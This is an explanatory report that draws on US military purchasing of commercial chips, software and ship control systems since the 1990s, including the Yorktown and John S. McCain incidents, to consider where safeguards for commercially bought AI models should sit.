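# Lessons from Military Purchases of Commercial Technology for Where AI Safeguards Should Sit

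## What did the 1990s reforms change, and where can a safeguard sit?

Armed forces buy much of their equipment from companies that design mainly for civilians. A product that a company sells on the open market and a military buys with little or no change is called commercial off-the-shelf (COTS). It comes with protections its maker chose for other customers, such as design limits, warnings, automatic cut-outs and licence terms. Here, "vendor safeguard" means any of these protections. The US Department of Defense ("the Department", which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) made buying COTS products its normal practice in the mid-1990s, and it now buys general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) from commercial vendors too. It therefore has thirty years of experience to draw on in judging which vendor safeguards work in military use and which protections the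 military has to supply itself.

The US Army spent years developing a wearable communications device under a programme called Nett Warrior, at a projected $12,000 each. In the early 2010s, after trials with soldiers, it cancelled that development and turned to an off-the-shelf replacement at $2,000, according to Federal News Network's *Buying commercial in DoD*. Lieutenant General Susan Lawrence, the Army's chief information officer, went through the old requirements to see where the money had gone. One called for testing the arm-worn display under a metre of water for two hours, though Lawrence pointed out that a soldier underwater that long would be dead.

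Equipment also falls into rivers without its owner, so the joke doesn't quite settle whether the requirement was needed. Dropping it saved the Army money but also removed a test. After that, unless the Army ran a new test of its own, the display's resistance to water depended on what the maker had designed and tested for with civilian customers in mind.

### Military specifications and the case against them

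The water test was part of a very large system of military specifications and standards. A military specification describes what a product must be or do, and a military standard sets out the materials and processes for making it. GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (1994), a report from the audit office of Congress, uses the example of an electrical circuit, where the specification might describe the kind of wire and the standard might describe how to fasten it and which tests to run. Officials called both "milspecs". GAO lists four main purposes for them: making products work together, getting products that perform in extreme conditions, protecting against contractor fraud, and giving more contractors a chance to compete. So a milspec was itself a kind of safeguard. It fixed the design, and the government knew what a pass meant because it had chosen the tests.

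By 1994 the military had about 31,000 specifications and standards, covering everything from nuclear weapons to chocolate chip cookies. *Blueprint for Change*, a report by a team the Department of Defense had set up in 1993, said there was little hope of keeping them current as budgets and staff shrank. Politicians focused on government specifications that were easier to ridicule. On a late-night television show in 1993, Vice President Al Gore smashed a glass ashtray on a maple plank and counted the pieces, as a specification supposedly required.

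The serious complaints were about cost, delay and technology. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD's Dual-Use Strategy* notes evidence that certain products made specifically for the Department cost more than comparable commercial ones. Reform advocates blamed regulation, overheads and the milspecs themselves. Commercial electronics makers brought out a new generation every three or four years, while a military system took around a decade, so many systems were out of date before any unit received them.

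The savings from reform were much less clear. Secretary of Defense William Perry spoke of billions of dollars, including about $700 million from electronics, but GAO's auditors found that officials had no reliable data to support those statements. Fourteen of the 24 recommendations in *Blueprint for Change* promised to save money or avoid costs, but the team had put a dollar figure on only two. GAO found recommendations similar to 17 of the 24 in eight earlier reports, going back to 1977, but the Secretary's order in 1994 was new.

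### The memorandum and the two acts

The Department of Defense's *Specifications & Standards* (1994), a memorandum Perry issued on 29 June, set an order of preference for buyers. Buyers were first to write a performance specification, which states what a product must do and leaves the design to the supplier. If that was impractical, they were to use a non-government standard, such as one from an industry association. They could use a military specification only as a last resort, with a waiver from a senior acquisition official.

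Buyers could still set demanding requirements, such as a display that survives a metre of water, but they needed a waiver to specify how it was sealed. Perry also told programme managers to challenge requirements at every level, and two of his other instructions bear directly on safeguards. The first was that the government should, as far as practicable, control only functional and performance requirements and leave detailed design to contractors. The second was that the services should reduce direct oversight by replacing testing and inspection during development and production with process controls and non-government standards. Perry made an exception for warship reactors, for which the Director of Naval Nuclear Propulsion continued to decide which specifications applied.

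In October the U.S. Congress put the preference for commercial products into law with the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994. The Act obliged defence buyers, as far as practicable, to:

- describe needs by function, performance or essential physical characteristics, so that commercial items could meet them;
- research the market before writing a new specification, and modify requirements in appropriate cases so that a commercial item would qualify;
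- require contractors and subcontractors at all levels to use commercial items as components.

The last duty put commercial parts into systems that no civilian would buy. Other provisions dealt with evidence. Congress told regulators to let a seller's existing quality assurance system replace government inspection or testing before delivery, as far as practicable. It also told agencies to use commercial warranties. If a seller restricted how the Department could use or release technical data on a commercial item, officials had to presume that the seller had developed the item with its own money, and the restriction stood unless the Department could show otherwise.

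In February 1996, President Clinton signed together two laws that were later named the Clinger-Cohen Act. *Federal Acquisition Reform Act of 1996*, Seitzinger's (1996) summary for Congress, explains that the procurement law freed sellers of commercial items from submitting certified cost and pricing data. It also let agencies use simplified procedures for commercial purchases of up to $5 million, at first for three years, and required a list of contracting rules that would not apply to off-the-shelf products. Supporters expected faster and cheaper buying, while detractors expected the government to pay more in the end. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Information Technology Management* explains that the other law repealed a 1965 law that had concentrated federal computer purchasing in a single agency. Each agency would now buy its own technology, appoint a chief information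 officer and keep track of its investments.

Commercial buying grew sharply after the reforms. Federal News Network counts 475 defence contracts under the simplified commercial procedures in 1996, when they were new, and nearly 13 million contracts under commercial procedures in fiscal year 2011, worth almost $75 billion, or close to a fifth of the Department's contract spending. In 1994 officials had to justify using a milspec, and they must now justify buying anything non-commercial. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §3453*, a summary of the current statute, they first need a signed memorandum confirming that no suitable commercial item exists.

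### Price and speed for control and evidence

The Department got lower prices and quicker access to new technology, at least in the cases its leaders liked to cite. Perry's favourite example was a kit that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one. *Perry Says Efficiency Leads to Savings* (Kozaryn, 1996) reports his claim that the kit would have cost about $42,000 under the old specifications and cost $14,000 under commercial standards. The higher figure was a projection, which makes the comparison less certain, but optimism alone probably doesn't explain so large a gap.

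In return, the Department gave up much of its control over design and over the evidence that a design works. The maker now chose the materials, ran the tests, and could often keep the technical data to itself. Colleen Preston, the official in charge of acquisition reform, said in Government Executive's *Reforming the Standards* (1996) that contractors "will be bearing a lot more risk" because the Department would stop dictating every detail. Contractors did take on more commercial risk, but whoever relies on a part still bears the risk that it fails in the field.

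This was only partly a loss. *Blueprint for Change* argues that the Department had been trying to ensure quality by testing almost everything, while modern manufacturers got better results from robust designs and controlled processes. A phone with millions of civilian owners also has a more extensive record of use than any small military production run could provide. For military uses that resemble civilian ones, the maker's evidence may well be better than the milspec evidence it replaced.

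Problems arise when military and civilian uses differ. A product's operating envelope is the range of conditions for which its maker has evidence that it works. The reforms gave makers no reason to extend that range to desert heat or a ship's magazine if civilian customers never went there, and the difficult cases soon involved electronic parts. Modification causes a similar problem. Under the 1994 Act, an item counts as commercial if it is "of a type" that the public customarily uses. In 2009 a Defense Science Board panel found that the Department used the term for eight different things, from products bought and used unchanged to products that did not yet exist. Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that the loose wording left officials "blindly buying" at whatever price the contractor set. Modification also weakens the maker's evidence, which comes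 from the version civilians use and becomes less relevant as the military version gains armour, new subsystems or a different job.

### Five places for a safeguard

If the maker's protections don't meet the military's needs, someone has to add protection elsewhere. Suppose the $2,000 Nett Warrior replacement is an ordinary smartphone, strapped to a soldier's arm and wired to a military radio. A safeguard could go in five places.

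1. In the product. The phone has a sealed case and a circuit that shuts the battery down when it overheats. These travel with the phone and work without a network.
2. In a service the vendor runs. The maker's servers scan apps for malicious code and can lock a stolen phone. The vendor can improve this protection overnight, or withdraw it, and a phone with no connection doesn't have it.
3. In the integrated system. The integrator, meaning the contractor or military office that builds a bought product into a larger system, adds a waterproof cover and encrypts messages in the radio. Users sometimes do this work themselves: soldiers in an Army experiment of the 1990s built a device to dim computer monitors, because the glow could have given away their position, as Kozaryn relates.
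4. In operating procedure. The unit bans lit screens after dark and has everyone carry a paper map.
5. In contract or law. The warranty lapses above a stated temperature, the software licence rules out certain uses, and radio law limits the frequencies.

A safeguard can often be moved. If the phone's own seal is poor, a cover will protect it, and if there is no cover, an order to keep the phone in a dry bag might. But each move changes who is responsible, and it only happens if someone knows that the first protection is missing. A milspec used to give the government that knowledge.

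General-purpose AI fits the same scheme but requires some new terms. A model is a program that turns an input, such as a question or a photograph, into an output by arithmetic on a very large set of numbers called weights. A developer sets the weights by training, a long automatic process that adjusts them, much of it using examples. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model, so vendors of the strongest models usually keep the weights on computers they control and let customers send requests over a network. Some developers instead publish their weights, and a model released this way is called an open-weight model.

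Alignment training shapes how a model behaves, including what it refuses and how far it follows its users' intent. It is a safeguard in the product. A technician can test the phone's thermal cut-out separately, but the effects of alignment training lie in the same weights as the model's skills. These effects are tendencies of varying strength more than fixed rules. A service-layer safeguard is a check that the vendor runs around the model, such as a classifier, a second program that sorts requests or answers and flags or blocks some of them. The integrator decides which data and tools the model can reach, and whether a person must approve an action before it takes effect. Procedure covers how staff check what the model produces.

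The fifth place for a safeguard is the usage policy, the contract terms that prohibit certain uses of the model. Such terms could enter government contracts long before the current models existed. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Computer software* (2026), agencies acquire commercial software under the licences that the public customarily gets, and have only the rights those licences specify. The rule applies only to the extent that a licence is consistent with federal law and otherwise satisfies the government's needs. It is also a slightly imperfect fit for AI, because a customer who reaches a model over a network is arguably buying a service. Even so, a vendor's restrictions come with the purchase unless someone negotiates them away, and in 2026 the Department and an AI vendor openly disputed the removal of such restrictions.

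### Reliability safeguards and use restrictions

People use the word "safeguard" for two things that raise different issues. A reliability safeguard helps a product do what its user wants, such as the phone's seal, the thermal cut-out, or training that makes a model follow instructions accurately and admit when it is unsure. A use restriction limits what the user may do with a working product, as when a licence forbids a purpose or a model refuses to help with one. A rough way to tell them apart is to ask whether a buyer who shared none of the vendor's scruples would still want the protection. That buyer would want the cut-out but not the licence term.

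Where a safeguard sits in an AI system doesn't show whether it creates an engineering problem or a dispute over authority. Alignment training and classifiers can each create both. The two can look identical to the user, because either way the product doesn't do what the user wants. A soldier whose phone shuts down in the heat and an analyst whose model refuses a question may both complain that a civilian safeguard got in the way. An engineer can satisfy the soldier with a better battery, but the analyst's complaint may come down to who has the authority to decide whether the model should answer.

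Vendors forbid some uses because they have no evidence that the product works reliably in them. Good test results would be a reason to lift such a ban, but not a ban imposed because the vendor thinks the use is wrong. Vendors don't always say which reason they have, and one clause can rest on both.

The 1990s reforms dealt almost entirely with reliability. None of the four purposes GAO lists for milspecs concerns what the military may do with the equipment, and Perry's memorandum is about who designs and who tests. Restrictions on use came in indirectly, through software licences. The older cases are therefore a better guide to what happens when a buyer takes over responsibility for making a product work than to what happens when a vendor wants a say in its use.

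## What happened when electronic parts were used beyond their makers' guarantees?

Electronic chips were an early and hard test of the bargain the Department made in the 1990s. A chip's operating envelope is unusually easy to look up, because its maker publishes a data sheet listing the temperatures, voltages and speeds at which it guarantees the chip. Much military equipment runs hotter or colder than the guaranteed range. For decades this mattered little because the large chip makers also sold versions they had tested for military use, but many of them stopped doing so in the 1990s.

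### Why the chip makers left

According to Radack, Cohen and colleagues' *Semiconductor Industrial Base Focus Study* (2016), the Defense Department accounted for more than half of the chip market in the mid-1960s. It paid high prices for early access to chips for missiles such as Minuteman II, and its purchases gave it influence over what chipmakers developed next. Hamilton's *Aging Military Electronics* puts the military's share at about 35% in the 1970s, 7% in 1984 and under 1% some time later. It was still just under 1% in 2016. Some of these figures cover American output and others world output, but the fall is far too steep to be explained by that difference.

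Hamilton explains that at 7% the military was still a good customer because it bought the most advanced and profitable chips. Commercial buyers later took over that end of the market too. Keller (1997) reported in *Intel set to quit military business* that Intel would stop taking military orders that December, as Motorola and Advanced Micro Devices had already done. Intel's military line included a processor for the F-22 fighter and another that most Navy sonar systems relied on. Barbara LaFara, the line's marketing manager, explained that engineers and test space had become scarce and would earn more on other products. Intel kept making commercial processors, but the military lost the versions Intel had built and tested for it.

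The timing makes it hard to blame Perry's 1994 memorandum, which told buyers to avoid military specifications, for makers leaving the military market. The National Academies' *Magnitude of the Problem* gives figures from a company that tracked standard military and aerospace parts. Makers discontinued 7.5% of them in 1986, 16.5% in 1994 and 13.5% in 1996. The highest of these figures is from the year of the memorandum, too early for the new policy to have caused much of it. Makers had a good reason to leave even without the reform, though it may have removed one reason to stay.

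A customer with 1% of the market has very little influence on design. Ted Glum, who ran the Department's microelectronics office, described chips as a technology "over which we have absolutely no market share influence". Radack and colleagues, who visited chip plants for the Department, report that a modern plant moves silicon wafers in sealed carriers of 25, and that one carrier can yield about 100,000 small chips, far more than most military programmes need. For a small order, the plant has to reset machines and use engineers it would rather assign to a bigger customer. The companies were willing to serve the Department, but not if that brought heavy restrictions or more oversight than their other customers required. So a military buyer who wants a chip to tolerate more heat can rarely get the maker to change it, and has to choose from the catalogue.

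The Department regained some influence for a time by paying for it. *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025) describes a ten-year contract that made IBM the Department's only provider of secure chip manufacturing. IBM then sold its plants to GlobalFoundries, which decided in 2018 not to pursue the most advanced chips. The Department kept its secure source but could no longer get the newest technology from it.

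### Temperature ratings and uprating

A commercial chip is usually rated for 0 to 70 °C and a military one for −55 to 125 °C. The commercial limits are partly convention. NAVSEA, the Navy command responsible for ships and their equipment, traces the 0 to 70 °C range to the 1950s, before anyone had made a microchip, and thinks engineers probably chose it to control leakage currents in early transistors. Das, Pendse and colleagues (2001) add in *Parameter Recharacterization* that makers tend to test and rate parts only for commercial uses. A chip with a 70 °C limit might therefore work well at 90 °C, but the buyer doesn't know whether it will, and the maker has little reason to find out.

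Integrators who needed chips to work outside the temperatures their makers guaranteed began to assess them themselves, a practice called uprating. An engineer first works out how hot or cold the chip will get in the finished equipment and how reliable it has to be, then measures how its speed, current and other electrical properties drift over that wider range. If they drift too far, the engineer can run the chip more slowly or cool it. In upscreening, a cruder method, the integrator tests each part at the temperature extremes and throws away the ones that fail. James Levie of Northrop Grumman, whose group used Intel's military chips in electronic warfare equipment, told Keller that screening commercial parts was one of several options, "none of which are very good".

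NAVSEA allows an integrator to exceed a part's operating temperature range after such an assessment, but not its maximum voltage, current or junction temperature (the temperature inside the chip). NAVSEA calls junction temperature the most critical temperature, but data sheets usually leave it out.

Uprating also changes who is responsible. Makers regard the temperature range as part of their warranty, so an integrator who goes beyond it loses that protection. NAVSEA holds the equipment manufacturer responsible for safety and performance, and explicitly not the government or the maker of the part. The rule is clear and probably fair, since the integrator chose the part. But the integrator may not know things the maker does, such as how much margin the design has or whether next year's batch will come off the same production line. Integrators who use an AI model for work its maker never tested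 are in a similar position.

*Rating and Uprating of Electronic Products* (Das, Pecht and Pendse, 2004) found that the use of parts beyond their ratings was widespread in many industries, and that the process was often ad hoc, with risks nobody could quantify. Mishra (2005), in *An Uprateability Risk Assessment Methodology*, warned that uprating, or qualifying a part for use beyond its ratings, can be slow and expensive, and that some parts fail to qualify. Mishra also noted that in 2002 some makers had begun to sell parts "closer" to military grade, so the market did partly respond. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Process management for avionics* (2018) now reserves uprating for cases with no reasonable alternative part or design.

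### What heat does to the failure rate

Engineers often estimate the effect of heat with a formula named after the chemist Svante Arrhenius:

AF = exp[(Ea/k)(1/T1 − 1/T2)]

AF, the acceleration factor, is the failure rate at temperature T2 divided by the failure rate at T1. Both temperatures are in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273). Ea, the activation energy, measures how strongly heat speeds up a particular kind of damage, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.62 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin.

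If Ea is 0.7 electronvolts, a common assumption for chips, then Ea/k is about 8,120. For a move from 55 °C (328 K) to 85 °C (358 K), the difference between 1/328 and 1/358 is about 0.000255. Multiplying the two gives 2.07, and exp(2.07) is close to 8, so the failure rate rises about eightfold. If a box contains 200 chips and one in a thousand fails each year at 55 °C, the crew can expect a failure about every five years at that temperature and every seven or eight months at 85 °C.

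The answer depends heavily on Ea, which varies from one kind of damage to another. The same temperature rise multiplies the failure rate by about 3 if Ea is 0.4 electronvolts, and by about 19 if it is 1.0. An integrator who takes 0.7 from a handbook is partly guessing. The calculation should also use temperatures at the junction, which the data sheet may not give.

The Arrhenius formula leaves out much of what can go wrong. *Uprating Electronic Components for Use Outside Their Temperature Specification Limits* (Wright, Humphrey and McCluskey, 1997) divides the risks of uprating into wear in the silicon, failure of the package around it, and loss of electrical performance. The formula models only the wear, such as the slow breakdown of an insulating layer. It doesn't account for vibration, or for a package that cracks because the equipment heats and cools on every flight. It also doesn't cover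 an undamaged chip that runs too slowly when hot and gives a wrong answer.

The formula's limits are clearest at the cold end of the range. It gives a failure rate about 24,000 times lower at −40 °C than at 55 °C, yet a commercial chip may not even start at −40 °C. The formula is useful for estimating how much sooner a working part will wear out, but only a test can show whether the part works at a given temperature.

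### Was the ban on military specifications too zealous?

William McNally, an Air Force lieutenant colonel who had taught at the Department's acquisition college, thought the services had been too quick to stop asking for such tests. McNally (1998), in *Will Commercial Specifications Meet Our Future Air Power Needs?*, supported Perry's memorandum, which still allowed military specifications with a waiver, but objected to how the services applied it. McNally reports that the Army had an unwritten rule that a programme manager who wanted approval should bring no military specifications at all. Some managers copied the text of a specification into the contract without its label, or listed it "for guidance only", which left contractors unsure what they had to do. The Air Force cut the specifications and standards for overhauling its C-130 transport aircraft from 200 to 5.

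McNally's more serious point was that engineers often rejected commercial chips because they had too little data on how the chips behaved in harsh conditions, and the reform did not by itself supply that data. Some vendors prevented the release of such data. One government organisation tested commercial power converters and planned to publish the results online, but gave up after threats of lawsuits. The Department was also cancelling standards for aircraft parts before industry had written replacements.

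During the 1991 Gulf War, however, many commercial electronic parts matched or outperformed their military counterparts at a much lower price, as McNally acknowledges. In a 1999 National Journal article, Jacques Gansler, the Department's chief weapons buyer, went further. He asked why anyone would replace a worn-out 1960s part with another of the same design when industry sold modern ones that did the same job, cost less and "break down far less often". Gansler was defending his own policy, but the claim is plausible because a newer chip can replace several older ones, which leaves fewer connections to fail.

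The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Gansler was comparing new parts with old ones, and a new commercial chip in a cooled cabinet may well be more reliable than an older part. McNally worried most about places like the inside of a fighter jet, where conditions can exceed a commercial part's operating range, and noted that engineers accepted commercial-grade boards on transport aircraft. Comparing failure rates in systems bought under the old and new rules would have helped settle the question. McNally asked for such a comparison, and knew of no measures in use except counts of specifications and projected savings.

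The Department abolished the waiver requirement in a memorandum of March 2005, quoted in Friedlander's *COTS in space*, so programme staff could again require military specifications where they judged them appropriate. Louis Kratz, who wrote the memorandum, denied that this was a return to the "old way of doing business" and presented it as a sign that the culture had changed. The memorandum also gave McNally much of what the 1998 article had asked for.

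### Counterfeit parts and section 818

Uprating starts with a genuine part, but repair shops can't always be sure of getting one. A chip may be in production for only 18 months, while the weapon that uses it may stay in service for 18 years, so shops often need parts that the maker no longer sells. They then turn to independent brokers, some of whom sell fakes.

In 2011 the Senate Armed Services Committee, under Carl Levin and John McCain, investigated how many counterfeit parts were reaching the military. Large contractors and some of their test laboratories reported about 1,800 cases from 2009 and 2010, involving more than a million suspect parts. Staff traced roughly 100 of the cases, over 70% of them to China. *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense* (2012), the record of a November 2011 hearing, describes how workers stripped chips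 from scrapped circuit boards, sanded off the markings and printed new ones. The new markings often showed a higher speed or a wider temperature range, but nobody had done the tests that uprating requires. McCain cited a trader who admitted relabelling used commercial chips as military ones.

The total is hard to interpret because it covers only part of the industry and only fakes that somebody caught, and the committee didn't compare it with the number of parts bought. GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012) found that none of 16 military-grade parts its investigators obtained through internet trading sites was legitimate, but that is better evidence about those sites than about the Department's usual suppliers.

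The individual cases are more informative, especially about testing. One Chinese supplier sent 18 memory chips for inspection, all genuine, and then sold another 10,000 for use by the contractor L-3, whose procedures let it accept them without further tests. L-3 noticed only when the chip's failure rate rose from 8.5% to 27%. By then it had installed suspect chips in more than 500 cockpit displays. Engineers at L-3 and Boeing told the committee that used parts were often as reliable as new ones, or that system tests would expose a bad one. General Patrick O'Reilly, director of the Missile Defense Agency, disagreed, because a counterfeit can pass every production test and still be near the end of its life. O'Reilly has the better argument, since a test at delivery shows that a chip works that day, and a forged history removes the usual reasons to expect it to last. Upscreening has a similar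 weakness even with genuine parts.

O'Reilly's agency had found suspect memory chips in the mission computers of its THAAD missile interceptors. Honeywell had bought the chips from an independent distributor, and the computers went to the agency through Lockheed Martin. The government paid almost $2.7 million for the repair. Levin wanted contractors to pay in future, whatever the type of contract. But AIN's *Senate Inquiry Finds Widespread Counterfeit Components* (2012) records that the committee faulted both the Department and its contractors in its final report.

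Congress acted before that report came out. Section 818 of the defence authorisation act for 2012, which became law on 31 December 2011, made contractors responsible for keeping counterfeits out and for correcting the problem if they failed. They could not charge the Department for the fake parts or for the repair. The text, which the UN intellectual property agency WIPO reproduces, contains several other duties:

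- Contractors had to buy from the original maker, its authorised dealers or other trusted suppliers whenever possible.
- If they bought elsewhere, they had to notify the Department and inspect, test and authenticate the parts.
- Anyone in the supply chain who suspected a counterfeit had to report it in writing within 60 days, with protection from civil liability for the report if they had made a reasonable effort to check.

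Under the ban on charging for repairs, a contractor who looked hard for counterfeits and reported them would have to pay for the repair, while one who never looked might pay nothing. A year later, Congress passed an amendment, reproduced in Wifcon's *Contractor Responsibilities in Regulations Relating to Detection and Avoidance*, that allowed exceptions for contractors with a working detection system. Blessing explains that under a 2016 regulation, a contractor could recover its repair costs from the government if the Department had approved that system and the contractor had reported the parts.

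The Act gave the Department of Defense 270 days, until September 2012, to write the regulations. Its rule (Department of Defense, 2014) took effect on 6 May 2014, about nineteen months late, and implemented only part of the section. A general duty on federal contractors to report counterfeits followed in 2019. In 2025 the Department issued a policy that requires evidence-based assurance in decisions about microelectronics. Blessing describes its main purpose as giving officials more ways to manage risk, particularly when they have no trusted supplier.

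## What happened to built-in protections when commercial systems ran warships?

The protections in a ship's control system are mostly software, such as a check that rejects an impossible number or a rule that two sailors must both act before control passes between them. This makes them harder to see than a chip's limits, which an integrator can look up on its data sheet. Whoever installs or operates the system may be able to leave these protections out, as happened on the cruiser USS Yorktown, which lost propulsion for some hours in 1997, and on the destroyer USS John S. McCain, where ten sailors died in a collision in 2017.

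### The zero on the Yorktown

The Yorktown was the test ship for Smart Ship, a US Navy programme to run warships with fewer sailors. In October 1996 the Navy began to replace its 1960s control consoles with toughened commercial PCs running Windows NT 4.0, a Microsoft operating system. According to *PCs let crew of USS Yorktown run a tight ship* (1997), an article in the government computing trade paper GCN, the bridge watch fell from 13 sailors to three.

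One program on this network, the Standard Monitoring and Control System, ran the ship's engines, fuel and electrical plant. It was only partly a commercial product. GCN's *Control-system designers say newer version could have prevented LAN crash* (1998) explains that the Canadian company CAE first developed it under a Navy contract. CAE later moved the displays to Windows NT because the Navy required NT for Smart Ship, but kept most of the control code from 1993.

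The failure came on 21 September 1997, off the coast of Virginia. GCN (1998) and GCN's *Smart Ship inquiry a go* (1998) give the Navy's account of it:

1. A fuel valve was closed, but the control system didn't show it as closed.
2. A petty officer tried to correct the reading by hand and entered a zero in a database field.
3. The software tried to divide by that zero, which has no defined result, and data overflowed the memory set aside for it.
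4. The overflow crashed the consoles and all 27 remote terminals on the network, and the ship lost control of its propulsion.

The crew later learned that they could bring everything back by changing the zero to any other number.

Accounts differ on how long the ship was out of action. In GCN's *Software glitches leave Navy Smart Ship dead in the water* (1998), Atlantic Fleet officials said it was disabled for about two hours and 45 minutes and denied that it had needed a tow. Anthony DiGiorgio, a civilian engineer who serviced the fleet's control systems, said it did need a tow and that repairs at the pier took two days. Both times may be right, since the first covers the loss of power and the second covers the repairs. Stutz (1998), in *Sunk by Windows NT*, reported that the ship then stayed in port for the rest of the weekend.

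Accounts of whether the ship was towed conflict. The ship's captain said it reached Norfolk under its own power. Captain Richard Rushton, who had commanded it until that June, said it used its emergency power units and had never needed a tow. But Ron Redman, an official in the Navy's Aegis programme office, said it had needed several tows after system failures. Rushton acknowledged two earlier losses of propulsion from similar overflows. These are probably the two power losses of about 30 minutes each that Rhea mentions in *Smart ship* (1998).

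### Was it Windows NT, the application or the missing check?

DiGiorgio blamed Windows NT, arguing that even a $2.95 calculator answers a division by zero with a zero and keeps running. Brian Markey, who ran a software company, tried three calculators and got an error message from each. In GCN's *Letters to the Editor* (1998), Markey explained that NT responds to such a division by raising an exception, a signal that an operation has failed, which the application is supposed to handle. If it doesn't, NT shuts the application down to protect other data, and Unix, the main rival system, does almost the same. Microsoft, CAE and Rushton also denied that NT was at fault. The official in charge of the Navy's inquiry said in August 1998 that so far it looked like "a basic programming problem".

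Markey was right about the division, but that explains only why one program stopped, not why 27 terminals stopped with it. DiGiorgio argued more convincingly that the machines shared bad data and that little in the design kept an error in one from spreading to the rest. Engineers could build a system with that weakness on either operating system. Redman said that NT had caused other shutdowns on the ship and that political pressure had led to the choice of NT. His claims are a reason to doubt that choice, but they aren't evidence that NT caused this failure.

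The missing input check is easier to explain. Rushton said that production versions of the control system had safeguards on their data fields, and that the project had intentionally left them out of the Yorktown's version until the wiring was complete. CAE installed the system in eight months, though such a job typically took three years, and the ship went to sea without the formal testing and software certification that CAE's products normally go through. CAE officials said their newer versions would have prevented the overload. They had a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim is easy to believe because changing one number was enough to restart the network.

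Rushton thought it unfair to judge a prototype by the standards of a finished product. That is reasonable for a ship on trials, but the Navy had also sent the Yorktown on a five-month counternarcotics mission with the new system. In March 1997 Navy evaluators, who may have known about the missing checks, found no major deficiencies and recommended the system for other ships. The project's final report, which the commander of the Atlantic Fleet approved less than four weeks after the failure, didn't mention it.

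The Navy first responded by training the system's managers to recognise a bad field and change the value. Installing a similar system on the other cruisers went badly for a different reason. Walsh reports in *Navy postmortem tries to pinpoint what went wrong with the 'Smart Ship'* that the first installation took 70 weeks instead of the planned nine. The Navy then cut back the commercial equipment and kept the old copper data cable. Engineers told Walsh that it was hard to fit a fully commercial control system to old ship machinery, especially in a hurry.

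### What can a licence disclaimer do?

Microsoft argued that the ship's programmers and administrators should have stopped the error from spreading. Some software makers take a similar position in their licences, stating that they did not design the product for hazardous uses such as weapons or nuclear plants. Microsoft's defence, as GCN reported it, didn't rely on such a clause.

A disclaimer can help the maker in a dispute over damages, and it warns a buyer who reads it that the maker has no evidence that the product is suitable for that use. It doesn't prevent anyone from installing the product or identify the checks an integrator would have to add. On the Yorktown it would probably have changed little, because Rushton's team already knew failures were possible and had accepted the risk. A disclaimer is also weaker than the usage policies AI vendors now write, which can forbid a use rather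 than just decline to vouch for it.

### The McCain's touch-screen bridge

The McCain's crew steered with the Integrated Bridge and Navigation System, from Northrop Grumman's Sperry Marine business, which had also supplied the Yorktown's bridge system. Marine Link's *Sperry Wins Integrated Bridge Deal* (2008) describes the first contract, which covered three sets for about $7 million and aimed to automate manual work so that destroyers needed fewer people on watch. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Northrop Grumman to provide integrated bridge and navigation systems* explains that the system combined navigation software, radar tracking and a ship control system that sent commands to the steering and engines.

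The navigation software was related to commercial products. Marine Link's *Sperry Marine Gets Contract* (2008), on a similar system for cruisers, notes that the company had supplied hundreds of merchant and passenger ships with systems based on the same software. It is much less clear how much of the ship control part, which confused the McCain's crew, came from commercial products. Its designers also had to plan for an attack that destroyed the bridge, which tanker designers normally don't have to do.

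In the normal mode, "computer-assisted manual", steering passed from one station to another only if sailors at both stations acted. In "backup manual" mode, a sailor at one station could take the steering alone. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the collision for ProPublica, explain that this let sailors elsewhere take over in an emergency without waiting for a response from the bridge, which might have been destroyed.

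Crews on the McCain and similar ships nonetheless often used backup manual mode. The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, told investigators that it gave a more direct link between the console and the steering, and that "we were more comfortable in that configuration". Miller and colleagues put more weight on distrust of the system. It had issued 63 alerts that August, mostly about steering and mostly quick to fix, and Sanchez ordered backup mode just after another false alarm. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision* (2019) notes that Sanchez didn't cite the earlier faults as a reason for that decision. The two explanations are compatible, since months of false alarms could easily make a captain more comfortable with the simpler mode. Under either explanation, the crew used backup mode for other reasons and lost the two-person check as a side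 effect.

### How the steering moved unnoticed

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the McCain entered the crowded Singapore Strait with one inexperienced sailor, Dakota Bordeaux, controlling both steering and speed. Sanchez ordered a second sailor to take over speed control at the lee helm, a neighbouring station. During the handover, steering control also moved to the lee helm. Both screens showed which station had control, but only in a small box of green text, and neither sailor noticed. Bordeaux turned the wheel, saw no response and at 5:20:39 called out a loss of steering.

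The National Transportation Safety Board, the civilian agency that investigates transport accidents in the United States, showed in *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* that the ship could steer the whole time. The board concluded that someone had probably taken the steering from the lee helm by accident. Bordeaux and two other sailors, one at the lee helm and one nearby, all denied touching the relevant controls. Investigators used the system's logs to rule out a malfunction, so they had good reason to suspect a human action, but they never established exactly what it was.

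A second error turned the ship. While the sailors were transferring control of the two propeller shafts one at a time, the throttles stopped moving together. When an officer ordered less speed, the sailor at the lee helm slowed only the port shaft, and the ship swung left towards the tanker Alnic MC.

One remaining safeguard was a large red button at the main console, which overrode every other station and brought the steering back there. According to the NTSB's findings, which PassageMaker reproduces, pressing it when the steering first seemed to fail would probably have prevented the collision. But many of the crew believed the button sent control to the backup station at the stern. When an officer ordered the stern station to take over, a sailor there pressed the button at that station, and seconds later a sailor on the bridge pressed the one there and took the steering back by mistake.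 Naval Safety Command's *TDINSH USS John S McCain Collision 21Aug17* adds that the stern station's rudder was already set to 33 degrees left, so the ship's rudder swung hard left when that station first took control. The stern station regained the steering at 5:23:27, and the ships collided 31 seconds later.

### Training, design standards and the return to throttles

NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures, and lists the use of backup manual mode as a contributing factor. The board also found that the design of the touch screens made the crew's errors more likely. The Navy's own report concluded that nobody on the bridge, including the captain and the second in command, was properly trained to use the console during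 a steering failure.

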